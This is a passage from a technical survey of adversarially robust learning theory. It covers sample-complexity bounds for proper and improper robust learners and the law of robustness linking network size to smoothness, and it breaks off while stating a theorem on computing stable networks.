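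The bound for conjunctions used a different definition, under which the classifier must match the true rule at every perturbed point. Gourdeau proves that under this definition no non-trivial class is learnable for every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. All the data may sit at one input where two candidate rules agree, while the rules disagree one flip away, so a learner cannot determine which rule is true from any number of examples.

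A class shatters a set of points if it can give them every combination of labels. Its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension $v$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from the other three. Otherwise the four form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So $v=3$ for lines. More generally, $v=d+1$ for linear classifiers on $d$ coordinates.

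Without an adversary, the realisable case requires on the order of $(v+\ln(1/p))/\eta$ examples. A learner that picks any classifier with the lowest training error in the class needs at most a logarithmic factor more. Such a learner is proper, meaning its output always belongs to the class. An improper learner may return a classifier outside the class. For example, if the class consists of single lines, it may return a majority vote of three lines, whose boundary can have corners.

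### A class that defeats every proper learner

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. In one instance of the construction, there are 300 inputs, all with label 1, whose perturbation balls do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs 0 at a single point inside each of the 100 chosen balls and 1 everywhere else. None of these points is one of the 300 inputs, and no two classifiers output 0 at the same point.

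The class cannot shatter two points, because two flaws of the same classifier always get equal labels and two flaws of different classifiers never both get 0. Every classifier also labels every unaltered input correctly. But each has a robust failure at exactly the 100 inputs chosen for it, so the patterns of robust failure are far more varied than the VC dimension suggests.

The data is now drawn uniformly from 200 of the inputs, and the learner does not know which 200. One classifier has zero robust error, because all its flaws are next to the 100 inputs that never occur. A sample of 100 examples contains about 79 distinct inputs, and many classifiers have zero robust training error on them. Each of these classifiers has its 100 flaws among the other 221 inputs, of which 121 do occur. Whichever of them the learner picks, its robust error averages about 27% over the possible sets of 200.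 Minimising robust training error fails because stability around the sampled inputs does not determine stability around the rest.

More examples would solve this instance, but for any sample size, some larger instance needs more. With $3m$ inputs and $m$ examples, a proper learner has an expected robust error of at least 1/4 on some distribution. Montasser and colleagues combine the instances for all $m$ into one class, still of VC dimension 1, for which no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

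An improper learner can classify the 300 inputs correctly by taking the majority vote of any three different classifiers. No two of them are wrong at the same point, so the vote outputs 1 everywhere.

### Compressing the sample

The same 2019 paper gives an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. The learner first minimises robust training error on every subset of about $v$ examples, which produces a finite pool of classifiers. Then it replaces each training example with all its perturbations. There may be infinitely many, but two perturbations are interchangeable if each classifier in the pool gives them both the same label, so one from each interchangeable group is enough.

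The next step is boosting, which repeatedly adds a classifier from the pool that does well on the points where earlier ones failed, until at least 5/9 of the votes are correct at every point. A subset of about $v^*$ of these classifiers keeps the majority correct. Here $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers whose outputs show every possible combination as the input varies.

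The final vote depends on only $k$ training examples, with $k$ of order $vv^*$, yet it is robustly correct on all $n$. A classifier built from $k$ examples whose robust error exceeds $\eta$ would pass on the other $n-k$ with probability at most $(1-\eta)^{n-k}$, and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose the $k$ examples. So with probability at least $1-p$, the robust error is at most

$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/p)}{n-k}$$

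For $k=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, this is about 9%. Solving for $n$ gives a sample size of order $vv^*/\eta$, up to logarithmic factors. For linear classifiers, that is about $v^2/\eta$. But for some classes $v^*$ is as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, which makes the bound exponential in the VC dimension.

### Voting removes the extra cost

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that the realisable case needs only on the order of $(v+\ln(1/p))/\eta$ examples, as in ordinary learning. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published an independent proof and extended the result to classes with no perfectly robust member, which need on the order of $(v+\ln(1/p))/\eta^2$ examples. Both bounds hold for every choice of perturbation sets, and no bound that holds for all of them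 can be smaller by more than a constant factor.

Both learners minimise robust training error on many random parts of the sample and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. A single classifier fails at an input if it mislabels any perturbation of that input, whereas the vote fails only if at least half the classifiers mislabel the same perturbation.

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the realisable case with a short counting argument. Their basic vote includes one classifier trained on each subset of the sample. Suppose each of the $n$ examples is left out in turn, and the vote trained on the rest fails at $q$ of them. For each failure $i$, let $z_i$ be a perturbed input that the vote mislabels. Every classifier trained with example $i$ labels $z_i$ correctly, but at least half of those trained without it do not. So at least one in 16 of the $2^n$ subsets gives a classifier that is wrong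 at $q/5$ or more of the points $z_i$.

The points $z_i$ are now fixed, so the ordinary VC dimension limits how many patterns of errors the class can produce on them. For $q\ge v$ there are at most $(eq/v)^v$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^n/\big(16(eq/v)^v\big)$ subsets. But all these subsets omit every example involved in the errors, and at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do that. Hence

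$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v$$

which is false once $q$ reaches $60v$. The expected robust error of a vote trained on $n-1$ examples is therefore at most $60v/n$.

In practice, a learner can use a random selection of about $v^*$ subsets instead of all of them. Montasser proved that, for some classes, a learner that accesses the class only through such minimisations needs at least that many of them, regardless of sample size.

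### What a given perturbation set requires

The VC dimension gives an upper limit on the number of examples needed, but some classes need far fewer. For example, the class of all possible classifiers has infinite VC dimension. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and one example is enough to choose between them.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a quantity that determines how many samples are required for each class of classifiers and perturbation set. They draw a graph whose nodes are all data sets of size $n$ that some classifier in the class labels robustly. An edge joins two data sets if they differ in one example and the two differing examples have opposite labels and share a perturbation. Given the other $n-1$ examples and the shared perturbation, a learner cannot know which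 label is right. Choosing a label amounts to pointing the edge at one of the two data sets, and an example is a possible robust error if its edge points away from its data set.

Their dimension $\mathfrak D$ is the largest $n$ for which the graph has a finite part where every choice of edge directions leaves some data set with at least $n/3$ such examples. A class is robustly learnable exactly when $\mathfrak D$ is finite. In the realisable case, the required sample size for a fixed failure probability lies between order $\mathfrak D/\eta$ and order $(\mathfrak D/\eta)\ln^2(\mathfrak D/\eta)$. Montasser's 2026 proof also shows that $\mathfrak D$ is at most a constant multiple of $v$, as the 2022 paper conjectured.

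The squared logarithm is still loose, and $\mathfrak D$ is hard to calculate because the graph can be infinite, as *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out. A simpler candidate is the largest $n$ for which some finite part of the graph gives every example in every data set an edge. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether it determines the sample requirement.

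The 2022 paper also shows a limit on learners that are given the perturbation sets only at their training examples, as in adversarial training. In its example, points come in columns of three. Every classifier in the class labels the top point 1 and the bottom point 0, but the middle point can have either label. A coin flip for each column decides whether the adversary can move the top point or the bottom point to the middle. A learner given all the perturbation sets can label every middle point correctly without any examples. A learner given them only at the training examples can do no better than chance on the middle points of columns with no examples, and its expected robust error is at least 1/6. This class has infinite VC dimension, so the example does not contradict the guarantee for voting.

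### Why particular data can need far fewer examples

A bound that holds for every distribution has to cover the worst one, which may put most of its weight on one input and spread the rest thinly over a shattered set. Real data may be very different. For linear classifiers on 784-pixel digit images, the VC dimension is $v=785$, and the bound $60v/n$ guarantees a robust error of at most 79% from 60,000 examples. At that sample size, it guarantees nothing for any class of VC dimension 1,000 or more. Networks easily exceed this dimension, since Kim and colleagues' result implies that a suitable architecture with $W$ parameters can shatter about $W^2$ points, up to logarithmic factors.

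Standard and robust learning can have the same worst-case sample requirement but need very different numbers of examples on particular data. In the Gaussian model with a million coordinates, one example was enough for low standard error, and about 100 were enough for low robust error at $\varepsilon=0.4$. Linear classifiers in this model have a VC dimension of 1,000,001, so both numbers are far below the distribution-free bound. Robustness can therefore multiply the number of examples needed on these data by a large factor without affecting the worst case.

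### Ignoring rare perturbations

Requiring the correct label for most perturbations of an input, rather than all of them, can reduce the number of examples needed. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls this probabilistic robustness and lets the classifier fail on a share $\rho$ of the perturbations of each input. For any small $\rho_0$, there is a hypothesis class for which full robustness takes on the order of $\ln(1/\rho_0)/\eta^2$ examples, while ignoring a share $\rho_0$ of perturbations takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$, as in ordinary learning. If the ignored share is one in a million, the logarithm is about 14.

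If ordinary learning of the class takes order $1/\eta^2$ examples, its VC dimension is bounded by a constant, and by the 2026 bounds a vote can then achieve full robustness with the same order of examples. The reduction in examples therefore applies only to learners that must choose from within the class. The guarantee is also much weaker than full robustness, because a network can withstand most perturbations and still fail under a chosen one, as Szegedy and colleagues' digit network did.

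### Replacing labels with unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled inputs can help without any assumption about the distribution. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) defines a smaller dimension, $v_{\mathcal U}$, as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while giving each input's entire perturbation set the same label. For linear classifiers and ℓ2 balls of radius $\varepsilon$, this means separating the points in every way with a margin of $\varepsilon$. If the inputs lie within distance $R$ of the origin, then $v_{\mathcal U}$ is at most about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, however many coordinates the inputs have. For $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this bound is 100.

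In the realisable case, $v_{\mathcal U}/\eta$ labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the failure probability. The learner uses them to find a classifier with low standard error, labels the unlabelled inputs with it, and runs a robust learner on the result. Carmon and colleagues' self-training on Gaussian classes works similarly. The total number of inputs is of the same order as before, but the number of labels can fall from at least order $n$ to a constant, for arbitrarily large $n$. Unlabelled data give no comparable saving in ordinary distribution-free learning.

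When no classifier in the class is fully robust, the method needs more labels, about $v_{\mathcal U}/\eta^2$, and guarantees only that the robust error is at most three times the lowest in the class, plus $\eta$. If the lowest robust error is 5%, the guarantee is 15% plus $\eta$. Getting within $\eta$ of 5% can take as many labels as learning without unlabelled data. Attias and colleagues also show that the learner still has to be improper.

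### Bounds that rely on a margin

A proper learner can match ordinary learning up to constants under stronger assumptions. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, consider scores with Lipschitz constant $L$ and replace the robust error with a loss that is zero only if the score clears the cut-off by at least $2L\varepsilon$. This guarantees a margin of twice the perturbation radius. For linear classifiers whose inputs have length at most $u$ and whose weights have length at most $w$, the robust error is, with probability at least $1-p$, at most the average training loss plus

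$$\frac{2uw}{L\varepsilon\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2n}}$$

The bound does not depend directly on the number of coordinates, but $u$ can grow with it. For example, a 784-pixel image can have length 28. At that length, with $w=L=1$ and 60,000 examples, the first term is 23% at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and more than 200% at 0.1. A larger radius in the formula shrinks this term but raises the training loss. If few examples have margins of twice the radius, the loss is large and the bound gives little information.

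### Proper learning and fixed architectures

Choosing the best network within one architecture and adversarially training a single network are both forms of proper learning. If such learning fails, the architecture may be too restrictive for the learner even though the data contain enough information for robust classification. Montasser and colleagues left open in 2019 whether a gap between proper and improper learning exists for neural networks of practical interest. Unlike an ordinary architecture, the class they used to show that proper learning can fail does not contain the constant classifier, which an ordinary network can represent by setting all its last-layer weights to zero.

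Proper learning cannot fail completely on digital images, because each input has a finite number $k$ of perturbations. As Montasser notes, minimising robust training error then takes about $v\ln k/\eta$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to 8 brightness steps, each of the 3,072 values can take at most 17 levels, so $\ln k$ is about 8,700. For some classes, a proper learner needs more examples by a factor of order $\ln k$, while voting avoids this factor entirely.

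The vote can itself be written as a larger network. This network runs the $N$ networks side by side, uses steep ramps to round their scores to 0 or 1, and adds the results. It has about $N$ times as many units as a single network and reproduces the vote except where a score is very close to its cut-off. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting and enlarging a network may be related ways of supplying the capacity that robustness needs.

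## How large a network must be to fit data smoothly

Fitting labels with a smooth function can take far more parameters (weights and biases) than fitting them without requiring smoothness. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that it takes about $d$ times as many parameters when the labels are noisy and the inputs are isoperimetric, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Their law covers many distributions, while the piece-counting argument of Bastounis and colleagues applies only to specially built data. However, the law limits the Lipschitz constant, not the margin.

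### The law of robustness

Suppose each of $n$ examples has a label between −1 and 1, equal to a target function of the input plus random noise. The noise level $\sigma^2$, which is the average variance of the label given the input, is the lowest mean squared error any function can reach on new inputs. A function whose training error is at most $\sigma^2-\Delta$, for some positive $\Delta$, must therefore have fitted part of the noise.

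Take a class of functions with $p$ adjustable parameters, and inputs with a typical length of about 1. With high probability over the sample, every function in the class that fits below the noise level in this way satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the sign hides constants and logarithms. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 then requires on the order of $nd$ parameters.

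### The proof for a finite class

Let the labels be 1 or −1 by coin flip, and fix a function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing any data. If the average of $f$ over all inputs is zero or negative, then $f$ outputs 1 only at inputs where it exceeds its average by at least 1. By isoperimetry, a random input does this with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$. If the average is positive, the same bound applies to the output −1. About half the examples have each label, so the probability that $f$ fits all $n$ examples is at most about

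$$\left(2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}\right)^{n/2}$$

Training picks the function after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover the whole class. In a class of $N$ functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most $N$ times the chance for a single function, which is called a union bound. This product is tiny unless

$$L\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{4c\,(\ln N+0.35\,n)}}$$

The bound depends on the number of parameters through $\ln N$. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, $p$ weights have at most $2^{32p}$ settings, so $\ln N$ is at most $22.2p$. For $p\ge n$, the bound is then about a tenth of $\sqrt{nd/(cp)}$.

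Bubeck and Sellke extend this argument to imperfect fits. A function whose error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise in the labels. But a smooth function is nearly constant on isoperimetric inputs, so it is unlikely to correlate with random noise. For real-valued weights, they replace the class of functions with a fine grid of weight settings, and the logarithm of the grid's size is $p$ times a logarithmic factor.

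### A construction that nearly matches the bound

Random points on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions are almost always more than 1 apart, since most pairs are at a distance close to $\sqrt2$. A version of Bubeck and Sellke's construction places a cone on each example:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\max\big(0,\;1-2\|x-x_i\|_2\big)$$

The cones do not overlap, so $f$ fits every label exactly with a Lipschitz constant of 2. Specifying $f$ takes the $d$ coordinates and the label of each of the $n$ examples, or $n(d+1)$ numbers.

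With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of $p/n$ dimensions. This shrinks the distances between examples by a factor of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so the cones must be steeper by the same factor, and the Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$. This works as long as the subspace has at least on the order of $\ln n$ dimensions. The law is therefore close to the best possible for fitting. But these functions are useless for prediction, because a new random input almost always falls outside every cone and gets a score of zero.

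### A data set the size of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images with $d=3{,}072$ values each, so $nd$ is about $1.5\times10^8$. The table shows $\sqrt{nd/p}$, without constants, for this data set and for one four times as large.

| Parameters $p$ | $n=50{,}000$ | $n=200{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 111 |
| 1 million | 12 | 25 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 2.0 |

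With $p$ fixed, four times the data doubles the bound. Keeping the bound where it was takes four times the parameters.

If a network's score is 1 or −1 at every example and its Lipschitz constant is 12, its margin is at least 1/12, about 8% of the typical length of an input. The margin may be larger, because the Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the steep parts may lie where inputs almost never fall.

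### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with adversarial training experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the images probably vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If $d$ is an effective dimension between 15 and 150, $nd$ is between about 1 million and 10 million. That is closer to the measured range than the 60,000 parameters given by the classical rule of one parameter per example.

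For ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values. The law then suggests that a robust network needs $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet by 2021 had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

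Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends heavily on the assumed dimension. They also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which gives $5.6\times10^8$ parameters, a size networks had already reached by 2021. They note that data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low, but nobody knows by how much. The MNIST comparison also equates a small Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm with high robust accuracy on new images in the ℓ∞ norm, which the law does not establish.

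### Noisy labels

Any lower bound on the network's size has to assume some noise in the labels. If the labels follow a smooth rule exactly and the model class contains that rule, a model with few parameters can fit any amount of data smoothly.

The number of parameters needed for a given Lipschitz constant also depends on how noisy the labels are. For an exact fit $\Delta=\sigma^2$, so the factor $\Delta/\sigma$ equals $\sigma$, and the number of parameters needed is proportional to the noise level $\sigma^2$. If the labels are 1 or −1 and 1% of them are flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ is $4\times0.01\times0.99$, or about 0.04. In the CIFAR-sized example, this reduces the number of parameters from 154 million to about 6 million. Omitting constants, the law requires about $4d$ parameters for each wrong label, and it requires the full $nd$ only when much of the labelling is noise.

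Bubeck and Sellke observe that the law does not apply if training stops once its error reaches the noise level. They expect some version to hold without noise, but proving it would require studying which functions training algorithms find, not only which functions exist.

A 2019 result by Gao and colleagues does not require noise. If a class can stably fit every labelling of every well-separated set of $n$ inputs, its VC dimension is at least of order $nd$. A class with VC dimension $v$ contains at least $2^v$ different functions, so a network with 32-bit weights again needs on the order of $nd$ parameters. But the fitting requirement is strict, because the class must handle even the worst data set and labelling.

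### Weights of limited size

If weights can be arbitrarily large, a single real number can select any one of an enormous number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$, regardless of the number of examples. For up to $2^d/100$ random points on a sphere with random labels, some value of the parameter very probably fits at least three quarters of the labels, but that value can be as large as $2^{2^d}$. The law therefore assumes that weights are at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$.

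Networks on a computer also meet this requirement, because a fixed number of bits per weight makes the class finite, so the finite-class bound applies at any depth. The same counting explains how Kim and colleagues can fit $N$ arbitrary labels with only about $\sqrt N$ parameters. Fitting all $2^N$ labellings takes at least $2^N$ different networks, so at 32 bits per weight a network needs at least $N/32$ weights. With only about $\sqrt N$ weights, their network must store about $\sqrt N$ bits in each, up to logarithmic factors.

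For real-valued weights, the bound for a network with $D$ layers is $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which seems to favour deep networks, but the factor $D$ almost disappears if the product of the layers' weight norms stays polynomial. The law also holds when weights are removed from a large network. If only $s$ weights are non-zero, $s$ replaces $p$ in the bound, which then depends only logarithmically on the network's original size.

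### Data without isoperimetry

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one cluster per class, if there are few clusters compared with $n$. For data on some curved surfaces, $d$ is the dimension of the surface instead of the number of coordinates. Whether photographs fit any of these descriptions is an empirical question.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the isoperimetry assumption. It proves that, for any input distribution inside a ball of radius 1 in any norm, fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\Delta\sqrt{n/p}$. Without isoperimetry, we know only that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ varies by at most $2L$ across the ball, which gives a concentration bound without the factor $d$.

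Wu and colleagues conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. This is nearly true for data on a sphere inside a fixed subspace of order $\ln n$ dimensions, where random examples are still a constant distance apart, so the cones need only about $n\ln n$ parameters. For isoperimetric data that fill all $d$ dimensions, the larger bound still applies. Wu and colleagues call their bound tight because of an earlier two-layer construction by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. But the size in that construction is the number of units, each with about $d$ weights, so it matches $\sqrt{nd/p}$ instead.

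A second bound, from Wu and colleagues, holds for functions of any size. Fitting the data below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\Delta\,n^{1/d}$, because $n$ points in a ball cannot all be farther apart than about $n^{-1/d}$, and close neighbours often have different noisy labels. Wu and colleagues call this growth with $n$ a curse of big data. In 3,072 dimensions, however, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 for 50,000 examples, and doubling it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many. Even in ten dimensions, the theorem's constants are so small that forcing a Lipschitz constant of 1 would take more than $10^{28}$ examples.

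One suggestion is that practitioners with very large data sets could use less data or add extra coordinates to the inputs. Adding constant coordinates would lower the bound, but it wouldn't move any two examples apart, so it couldn't make the fit smoother.

### Average margin instead of slope

A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant does not prove instability, so von Berg and colleagues replaced the constant with the average ℓ2 margin over random inputs, which they call class stability. They adapted the measure from work by Liu and Hansen that first appeared in 2024.

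Their theorem assumes isoperimetric inputs and a finite class of $N$ classifiers, with $p=\ln N$ at least $n$. Suppose every classifier in the class has a true error rate of at least $R^*$, for example because some labels are random. With high probability, any classifier whose training error is at least $\Delta$ below $R^*$ then has an average margin below

$$\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{6K}{\Delta}}\right\}$$

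for a constant $K$. With $p=n$ this is of order $1/\sqrt d$, or about 2% of the typical input length for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The limit reaches order 1 only when $p$ is of order $nd$.

The proof replaces the classifier with a smooth function that agrees with it on most inputs. The signed distance to the decision boundary has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its sign is the label. If the average margin is $S$, we can replace the jump at the boundary with a ramp that reaches −1 and 1 at distance $S/2$. The ramp has slope $2/S$, so the resulting function has Lipschitz constant $2/S$. It differs from the classifier only at inputs with margins below $S/2$, which isoperimetry makes rare. A finite class of such functions cannot fit noise unless it is large.

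Under isoperimetry, the margin is close to its average on almost all inputs, because it is a function with Lipschitz constant 1. A large average margin therefore means that few inputs are fragile. On data that are not isoperimetric, many inputs can be fragile even when the average margin is large.

For real-valued weights, von Berg and colleagues need a stricter measure, because a tiny change to the weights can flip every label if the scores are close to the cut-off. They use the average distance between the score and the cut-off, divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the average margin.

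### Margins of networks with different widths

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues ran several ℓ2 attacks on each test image and recorded the size of the smallest change that altered the network's label. If every attack up to size 2 failed, they recorded 2, which understates the margin. If an attack succeeded, the recorded value can overstate the margin, because the attacks may have missed a smaller change. They nevertheless describe the results as conservative lower bounds.

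The estimated average margin usually rose with width and then levelled off. For the eight-layer MNIST networks, however, it first fell as width increased from the smallest sizes. The narrow networks had trained for up to seven passes over the data before reaching 99% training accuracy, while the widest needed only two. When von Berg and colleagues trained every width for seven passes, the margin rose with width throughout. Training time therefore affects the margin separately from size, and comparisons that stop each network at a fixed training accuracy mix the two effects.

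The widths tested are too small to check the law's main prediction. Between widths 256 and 2,048, the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks grow from about 1.2 million to 36 million parameters, still well below $nd$. The theorem's limit rises about fivefold over that range and keeps rising beyond it, so something else must cause the levelling off. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks approach the best boundary their architecture can learn, although test accuracy was only around 50%.

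Two further experiments tested the assumptions. On MNIST, networks whose units jump from 0 to 1, and whose scores therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant, showed the same rise with width. On synthetic Gaussian data with a linear classification task, the average margin rose with width and then levelled off when the variance was small. When the variance, and so the isoperimetry constant, was larger, the margin became erratic and fell for the widest networks. This suggests that concentration matters in practice, but a task that one flat boundary can solve is a poor test of whether stability needs a large network.

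### From a smooth fit to robust error on new inputs

The law concerns the training error and the Lipschitz constant, but users care about robust error on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between these quantities "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) established part of this relation for squared error.

Their first step is short. If a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a training error of at most $\sigma^2-\Delta$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes its output by at most $L\varepsilon$. Its robust training error is then at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\Delta}+L\varepsilon)^2$. On new inputs no function can do better than $\sigma^2$, even without an adversary. The robust error on new inputs therefore exceeds the robust training error by at least

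$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\Delta}+L\varepsilon\right)^2$$

When 5% of labels are flipped and a network fits the training data exactly, with $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, its robust error is at most 0.04 on the training set and at least 0.19 on new inputs. The gap comes from the memorised noise, so it would exist without any perturbation. A smooth fit to noisy labels can therefore look much more robust on the training set than it is on new inputs.

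More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on $L$. Their bound for all Lipschitz functions at once has order $n^{1/d}$, the same as that of Wu and colleagues. Their bound for functions with low robust error depends on the perturbation radius. For an exact fit, it levels off at $\sigma/\varepsilon$ as $n$ grows, so the bound of Wu and colleagues eventually exceeds it. Neither of their bounds contains the number of parameters, so an engineer cannot use them to determine how large a network must be for low robust error.

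### When robust generalisation takes exponential size

In 2022, Li and colleagues studied classification without label noise, with classes at least $2r$ apart. They proved that a ReLU network with about $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can correctly label every point within any fixed radius below $r/2$ of each of the $n$ training examples, and that at least order $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters are necessary.

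Achieving low robust error on new inputs can require a vastly larger network, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. The hard case is a grid of points in the unit cube. The first $d-1$ coordinates give each point's position on the grid, where points are at least $2r$ apart. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below for the other. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate makes no errors, and an efficient algorithm can learn it from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

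The adversary sets every point's last coordinate to exactly 1/2, which removes the label information it carried, as erasing the second coordinate does in the striped data of Bastounis and colleagues. The network can then use only the grid position to predict the label, and the labels on the grid can form any pattern. A network's VC dimension grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so small networks cannot produce all these patterns. If the inputs are spread evenly over the grid, then for some pattern, every ReLU network with fewer than order $(2r)^{-(d-1)/6}$ parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. With $2r=0.1$ and $d=784$, that is about $10^{130}$ parameters.

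Limited data is also an obstacle. A sample of $n$ examples contains labels for at most $n$ of the $10^{783}$ grid positions. If the pattern is random and the adversary has hidden the last coordinate, no learner can infer the remaining labels, however large its network. The theorem shows that separated classes can have a stable boundary too complicated for any feasible network, but it does not show that this is likely for images, whose classes presumably follow far more regular rules than a random grid pattern.

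Li and colleagues also considered data on a $k$-dimensional surface inside the $d$-dimensional cube. If the adversary must stay on the surface, the sufficient size is exponential in about $k\ln d$ instead of $d$. Some data still require a size exponential in $k$. For MNIST, which they describe as having nearly 10 intrinsic dimensions, the bounds barely constrain the required size. With $2r=0.1$, a perturbation radius of $r/2$ and constants omitted, the necessary size is about 2 parameters and the sufficient size is around $10^{200}$.

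How much harder it is to fit data robustly than ordinarily may also affect what networks learn. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network trained only to minimise ordinary error learns simple features that are easy to fit and ignores more complex robust ones. It proves that robust accuracy may be low when the perturbed data are harder to fit than the original data.

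### Large networks that remain unstable

A network with $nd$ parameters can fit the data smoothly, but training may still find an unstable fit. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that whether it does depends on the model. They measured sensitivity at a new input as the length of the input times the slope of the score there. A stable model has a sensitivity of order 1, however large $n$ and $d$ are.

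Their first model, random features, is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. For noisy labels and a smooth activation function with a non-zero average slope, such as tanh, the sensitivity at a new input is at least of order $n^{1/6}$. This holds for any number of units well above both $n$ and $d$, if $n$ is below about $d^{3/2}$. The sensitivity therefore doesn't fall towards zero as the network grows, although the law's lower bound does. Extra units increase each training example's influence on the slope at a new input, but training divides that influence by a quantity that grows in proportion, so the two effects cancel.

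The growth is slow, since doubling $n^{1/6}$ takes 64 times as many examples. But the result is stronger than the law in one respect, because it shows that random features are steep at almost every new input, while the law allows all the steep places to lie far from the data.

The second model, the neural tangent kernel, approximates a two-layer network whose first-layer weights stay close to their initial values during training. For an even activation function, which gives the same output for $t$ and $-t$, Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to a logarithm. This bound matches the law, so enough parameters guarantee a smooth fit in this case. The proof requires the number of units to be at most of order $d$ and, for this rate, at least of order $n$, so it only covers samples no larger than about the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is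 a few thousand of the 50,000 training images.

Simulations by Bombari and colleagues support the view that the activation function matters. With the even function $t^2$, sensitivity kept falling as either model grew. With tanh it levelled off, and in the tangent kernel model it did so at a value about ten times higher. The difference also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conjecture that an even activation function, which the ordinary ReLU is not, may be essential for stability in the tangent kernel model.

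## Limits on computing a stable network

An accurate and stable network can exist even if no algorithm can find it from the training examples, or none can do so in a reasonable time. The universal approximation theorem, for example, guarantees that a network arbitrarily close to any given continuous function on a bounded region exists, but not that an algorithm can find it. Gradient descent sometimes finds a less stable network, but another algorithm might find the more stable one.

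### Inputs read to finite precision

Bastounis and colleagues also proved a theorem about computing a network that fits its training set. The algorithm receives only approximations of the inputs. It can request every coordinate to within $2^{-k}$, for any $k$, and it decides while running when it has read enough. Its answer must be correct for any valid approximations it receives. Real software also works with approximations, since a computer rounds numbers such as 1/3 to a finite number of binary digits.

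Fix an architecture with hidden layers of $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$ units, and take $r$ training examples with

$$r\;\ge\;3\,(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)$$

The algorithm must return some network's outputs on the training examples, and that network's cost must be within a set tolerance of the lowest possible. The theorem assumes that, for some $t<1/2$, any cost no greater than this tolerance puts every output within $t$ of its label.

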